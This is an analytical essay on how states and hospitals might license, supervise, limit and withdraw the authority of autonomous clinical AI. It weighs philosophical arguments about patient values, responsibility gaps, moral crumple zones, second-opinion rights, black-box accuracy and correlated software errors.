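Emanuel, Wachter and Bergman propose licensing autonomous AI somewhat as states license physicians. Regulators could then use familiar powers to limit a system to certain work, supervise it closely at first, and suspend it after serious errors. Utah is considering this and three other long-term models. State officials presented all four in slides to the medical licensing board and asked for help evaluating them.

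| Model | What it would involve | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works with a physician who oversees it | Oversight can become a formality |
| Physician licensure | FDA evaluation, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, then continuing enforcement | The software may change after it qualifies |
| Clinical trial framework | Evidence from structured, monitored trials | Trials end, while patients and software keep changing |
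| AI lifecycle management | Continuous checks for harm, bias and declining performance | Some patients may be harmed before a fault shows |

A state could combine these models. It could use a trial to determine whether a system should have authority at all, a supervised residency to test whether it works in local clinics, and continuous checks to see whether it still does. Collaborative practice differs most from the other models because it keeps a physician involved indefinitely. It suits decisions in which the physician adds something, such as an examination, better than decisions in which physician review mostly changes correct answers to wrong ones.

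The comparison with a physician's licence fails in two ways. A careless physician harms their own patients, whereas a faulty update can reach every patient of a system on the same day. States also license physicians for medicine in general and trust them to recognise the limits of their competence. An AI licence should cover one task and one version of the software, with a new review after any change that could affect decisions. Regulators do have an advantage with AI, since they can test a program on thousands of past cases before it treats anyone and can suspend every copy at once.

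Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose that AI earn authority in three stages. At first, it only monitors cases and alerts people. Once it has proved reliable, it may recommend actions that people still review. It may act directly only after convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour, and then within narrow limits and under continued supervision. All three authors are affiliated with healthPrecision, a company in New York, but they are right in their central point that a good accuracy score should not automatically bring more authority, because the worst errors may occur in the most dangerous cases.

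A hospital also needs rules for taking authority away, and it should write them before it grants any. Otherwise, people who already depend on the system will decide whether a fault is serious enough to withdraw its authority. Suppose independent physicians check 300 random cases a month, and the hospital has accepted a serious error rate of 1%. It could agree to restore prior review whenever they find eight or more serious errors in a month. If the true rate stayed at 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every seven years. If the rate rose to 3%, the rule would have about a two-thirds chance of detecting the rise in the first month and a 90% chance within two.

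Events such as a major software update, a single death that review would probably have prevented, or the loss of the data needed to check results should trigger the same response without waiting for a count. The company that sells the system should have no veto. Authority could also expire on a fixed date unless a regulator renews it, as Utah's waivers do.

These rules will work only if somebody can take over from the algorithm. A breast-screening programme that leaves 7,000 of every 10,000 scans unread by radiologists would need 14,000 more readings if it returned to double reading. Before it stops reading those scans, the programme should know which radiologists would do that work and when they last practised it.

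## Arguments for keeping some decisions with people

Keeping radiologists in practice prepares a hospital for software failures. A harder question is whether people should keep some decisions even if software predicts outcomes better than they do. An objection based only on the software's errors weakens as models improve, and where physicians' review lowers accuracy, the same reasoning favors the software. Philosophers have therefore looked for reasons that do not depend on the average error rate.

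### Treatment choices and the patient's values

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that such rankings threaten patients' autonomy, because the program ordered treatments by how well they prolonged life, regardless of what the patient cared about. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, she also feared that people would see the computer as "figuring out the right answer" and forget that the choice involves values.

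Cancer trials usually measure survival or the time before the disease progresses. The ASCO Post's *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* points out that many people may care more about quality of life, and others may prefer a shorter life with less time in hospitals and clinics.

Suppose a program correctly predicts that a patient will live 36 months on treatment A, with constant nausea and fatigue, or 24 months on treatment B, with few side effects. Let *w* be the value the patient puts on a month with the side effects, compared with a month without them. Treatment A is then worth 36*w* good months and treatment B is worth 24, so A is better only if

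36*w* > 24, or *w* > 2/3

| Value of a month with side effects (*w*) | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.8 | 24 | A |
| 0.5 | 18 | 24 | B |

A program that ranks treatments by survival puts A first for both patients. A better forecast would not fix this, because the forecast is already right. Accuracy still matters. If A really offered only 30 months, a patient would need a *w* above 0.8 to prefer it, so someone with a *w* of 0.75 who chose A because of the wrong forecast would have been better off with B.

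Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, replied that machine learning is better placed than "overworked oncologists" to take a patient's values into account. A program could ask about side effects over several evenings, show what each answer implies and start again when the patient has second thoughts. It could also learn things that a single weight leaves out, such as a patient's wish to be alive for a grandchild's birth in 30 months. Di Nucci added that physicians have always been able to steer patients by how they present the options, so it is odd to worry about this only when software does it.

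The two positions are closer than they seem. McDougall wanted systems that adapt to each patient's values, not a ban. Di Nucci would let Watson advise but finds it more troubling to let it decide. He also warns that including a patient's values in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A developer can avoid this by having the program forecast survival and side effects first, then apply weights that the patient can see and change. The patient in the example could change *w* from 0.5 to 0.8 and see the ranking reverse.

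A program that asks the patient for *w* and then recommends a treatment has not taken over the decision, because the patient's answer settled it. If the program instead estimated *w* from other people of the same age with the same disease, it would be predicting the patient's choice, perhaps correctly, without the patient having made one.

McDougall's argument therefore supports the patient's authority more than the physician's. An oncologist who picks A without asking the patient makes the same mistake as Watson. The argument also matters much less for some decisions than for others. Nearly everyone with signs of diabetic eye disease would want a referral, whatever else they value. People who use insulin can agree on a glucose target once and let the pump calculate 288 doses a day.

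### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what happens when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This division fails for software that keeps learning after release, because the manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour and the operator cannot control it. If the software then harms someone, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

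One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy person wrongly diagnosed with cancer suffers real harm, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame a programmer who chose the less dangerous kind of error, provided everyone knew the program's limits. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would not help, because the program is meant for places without one.

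The responsibility gap is narrower for most medical software in use, because it does not learn from each patient. IDx locked its eye-screening program before the trial and learned from the trial that the program missed about 13% of cases. Matthias anticipates this argument and objects that a known error rate cannot settle who is responsible for an error, because it does not guarantee that none will occur. He is right about blame for a particular missed case, but a company that sells a program knowing its miss rate, or a screening committee that sets a cut-off, has made a choice it can be asked to justify.

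Governments can also hold companies and hospitals accountable without finding anyone at fault. Matthias himself notes that societies use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Digital Diagnostics already accepts liability by contract for its software's performance, and a law could require every manufacturer to do the same. A hospital can investigate an error, explain it to the family and withdraw the program. The family would still have no individual to resent or forgive, which may matter a great deal to some people. After a missed case of eye disease, though, money for treatment and a corrected program would probably help more than having someone to blame.

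### Blame without control

Hospitals can make things worse by naming a human supervisor, even if this appears to close the responsibility gap, as Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones*. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

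One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost the automatic protections they were used to. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected its readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

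American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part. Elish explains that under the rules for certifying autopilots, the system counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure is attributed only to the pilot.

A physician who supervises AI could end up in the same position. If a clinic expects a physician to approve 200 renewals an hour, each gets 18 seconds. If a patient then bleeds because of a drug interaction recorded only in another hospital's files, the clinic's records will show that a physician approved the renewal. Laws that require human review can make this worse if they name a reviewer without ensuring that person has enough time and information.

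People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The display indicated that a dose had not been delivered when it had, so technicians gave more. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients' complaints of pain, and because investigators had spent months on the case and blamed the manufacturer before the public heard of it.

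Elish studied a handful of accidents and their coverage in the American press, not court judgments, so her work shows how blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does. It still suggests that, in fairness, hospital reviewers should answer for errors they had the time, information and authority to catch, and the hospital or the manufacturer should answer for the rest. Where a reviewer could catch almost nothing, it would be more honest to have no reviewer and hold the manufacturer responsible from the start.

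### The right to refuse or contest

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), Thomas Ploug, a Danish philosopher, and Søren Holm, a physician and philosopher, defend a patient's right to be diagnosed by physicians alone. Their main justification is political. Citizens may reasonably worry about AI's role in future society, and they should be able to act on those worries when they are patients. This reason does not weaken as AI becomes more accurate. According to van Kolfschooten (2024) in the *Medical Law Review*, the traditional set of patients' rights does not include a right to refuse automated medical decisions, so the nearest equivalent in EU law is the data protection rule that the Court applied to SCHUFA's credit scores.

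However, a patient who refuses AI also gives up whatever it does better. Ploug and Holm expect more people to waive the right to refuse as the benefits grow. They therefore add a right to a second opinion, which lets a patient correct an error and still benefit from AI. They argue that AI will inevitably harm some people, that people have a right to protect themselves effectively, and that a second opinion protects them better than refusal does. To use the right to a second opinion, patients need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how work is divided between it and health professionals.

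Ploug and Holm would accept a second opinion from an independent AI system as well as from a physician. They also think patients should be able to choose a decision made by AI alone if it is likely to turn out better than one involving people. Patients who use these rights could therefore end up with less involvement from physicians. In 2025 Ploug and others called for rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*.

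One practical objection to a right to a physician is that it requires physicians who can still do the work. In screening, the extra work looks manageable. Based on the Norwegian figures, radiologists would do 6,000 readings for every 10,000 women if nobody read the lower-risk 70% of scans. If 5% of women refused, radiologists would have to read about 350 more scans twice. These 700 extra readings would add 12% to their work and give them regular practice on normal scans.

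The right is less useful where the alternative to AI is no care. A clinic in a region without eye specialists can let patients refuse the software but has nothing else to offer them. Because patients have to invoke the right, it also protects mostly those who are well enough to do so. UnitedHealth's critics allege that only about 0.2% of its policyholders appeal when it denies coverage, and a right to contest a diagnosis could go unused too. Regulators would still need to check the cases that nobody contests.

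### Tested accuracy or an explanation

Many of the most accurate programs cannot give reasons for an individual result in terms a physician would recognise. Some critics think clinicians who rely on such a "black box" neglect their duty to patients. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends judging these systems by their accuracy in tests rather than by whether anyone can explain their results. Medicine already works this way in places. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because trials showed that it steadies patients' moods, without agreeing on how it does so.

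Medicine's history also shows that a convincing explanation can be wrong. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, recall that physicians once blamed sudden infant deaths on an enlarged thymus, a gland in the chest that they thought was blocking the airway, and gave infants radiation to shrink it. But their idea of a normal thymus came from the bodies of poor children, whose glands had shrunk through illness and malnutrition. The "enlarged" glands were healthy, and the radiation raised the risk of thyroid and breast cancer in thousands of people. Any of those physicians could have explained the treatment to a parent, but a controlled trial would have been more useful than the explanation.

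Several papers reply to London. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they can't, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. That is sensible advice for software that a clinician has to adopt, but it has little bearing on software that acts alone. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which a physician follows a recommendation without understanding it and the patient then follows the physician. This is a real danger in choices like the one between treatments A and B. But the patient making such a choice needs a clear account of the likely outcomes and how certain they are, which a program can provide without revealing how it calculated them.

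Ploug and Holm similarly distinguish explaining a diagnosis from showing which parts of a scan influenced a result. A physician who explains a diagnosis judges what the patient can take in, what they fear and what they need in order to choose. Showing the influential parts of a scan involves none of these judgments. If Ploug and Holm are right, making software more transparent to engineers will not satisfy patients, who may be better served by a well-tested black box and a good communicator.

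London's standard depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a program predicts which pneumonia patients are in danger partly by recognising images from the portable X-ray machine that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would score well there but badly at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone. An explanation might expose this shortcut in advance, but so would a test at the second hospital. Explanations are most valuable for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for, so developers should seek explanations even if regulators do not require them for approval.

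### Facts that nobody entered

Janhonen and colleagues also describe an algorithm that helps decide when patients can leave hospital. It might recommend sending a patient who cannot walk on level ground home for physical therapy, because the record does not mention that the patient's home has stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom. That recommendation may be reasonable given the data, but a nurse who asked about the patient's home would know that it was wrong.

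Collecting more data, as developers may propose, would only partly solve this problem, because designers cannot list in advance everything that might matter. It works for facts that somebody has thought of. Once the nurse records the stairs, the algorithm can take them into account, and a chatbot can ask every patient about stairs. More data helps less when a patient glances at a partner before answering, or when a patient's account of a fall doesn't match the bruise.

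The advantage belongs to anyone who has met the patient, whether or not they are a physician. An insurer's medical director who reads the same record as the algorithm has no more information than it does about the stairs in the patient's home. The argument therefore supports letting someone who has seen the patient stop a discharge, but not requiring a signature from someone who hasn't. It also applies more to a discharge, which depends on how a person lives, than to reading a retinal photograph, which already contains most of what the program needs.

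Hospitals could require clinicians who override an AI to record whether they knew something the software did not or weighed the same facts differently. The first kind of override should improve results much more often than the second, and hospitals could use the records to check. If it does, they could let staff override freely when they have facts the software lacked and ask for a second opinion on other overrides.

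### One error repeated across many patients

Ploug and Holm point out that a locked program always gives the same output for the same input. If it is wrong for one patient, it will be wrong for every patient with the same data, and running it again will not correct the error. Physicians can reconsider a case and change their minds, and two physicians often make different mistakes.

The invented figures below show how this can matter even when the software is more accurate overall. Of 100,000 patients, 500 have an unusual form of a disease. The software misreads all 500 cases, while each physician misreads 40% of them. In the last row, each unusual case gets a second reading, either from the same software or from another physician who judges independently, and one correct reading is enough for a correct diagnosis.

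| | Software | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 500 unusual cases | 500 | 200 |
| Errors among the other 99,500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Unusual cases still wrong after a second reading | 500 | 80 |

Patients do better overall with the software, but those with the unusual form of the disease do much worse, and running the same program again will not find them. They may also belong to a group that already gets poorer care. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex illness. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

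Physicians can also share errors. The thymus treatment spread because physicians had learned the same false anatomy, and a second opinion would probably have confirmed the first. A shared error in software is easier to correct once somebody finds it. The developer can fix every copy with one update, and the hospital can search its records for the patients affected, whereas changing what thousands of physicians believe can take years.

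The difficulty is finding the error. Blind checks on a sample, by physicians or by a different program, can reveal groups of patients that the main program misreads. The second program has to be substantially different, because two products that learned from the same images or run on the same underlying language model may fail on the same patients. Ploug and Holm leave open how to establish that two systems are independent enough. Until somebody answers that question, physicians who do some of the work without AI are the most dependable source of a different opinion.

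### Limits in principle and conditions

One way to tell whether an argument sets a limit in principle or only a condition is to imagine a program whose predictions are never wrong. Such a program would have allowed for the stairs and would have no errors to repeat. A second opinion would have nothing to correct, and nobody would need an explanation to guard against a mistake. These arguments therefore set conditions on autonomy, which a system can meet to varying degrees. They can justify keeping a decision with people for many years, but only while the evidence that a system meets the conditions falls short.

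However accurate the forecast, the choice between treatments A and B would still depend on *w*, and the political argument for refusing AI would still hold. Both arguments leave authority with the patient, who may ask for a physician or let a machine make the whole decision.

Responsibility is partly a condition for moving authority to algorithms and partly a limit on how much can move. Companies and hospitals can use contracts, insurance and law to provide for compensation and investigation. Responsibility is harder to provide for when a decision overrides the patient's own will, as when a psychiatric hospital detains someone who wants to leave. Even if an algorithm could forecast perfectly that the patient has a 10% chance of serious self-harm, someone would still have to judge whether that risk justifies detention and defend the judgment to the patient.
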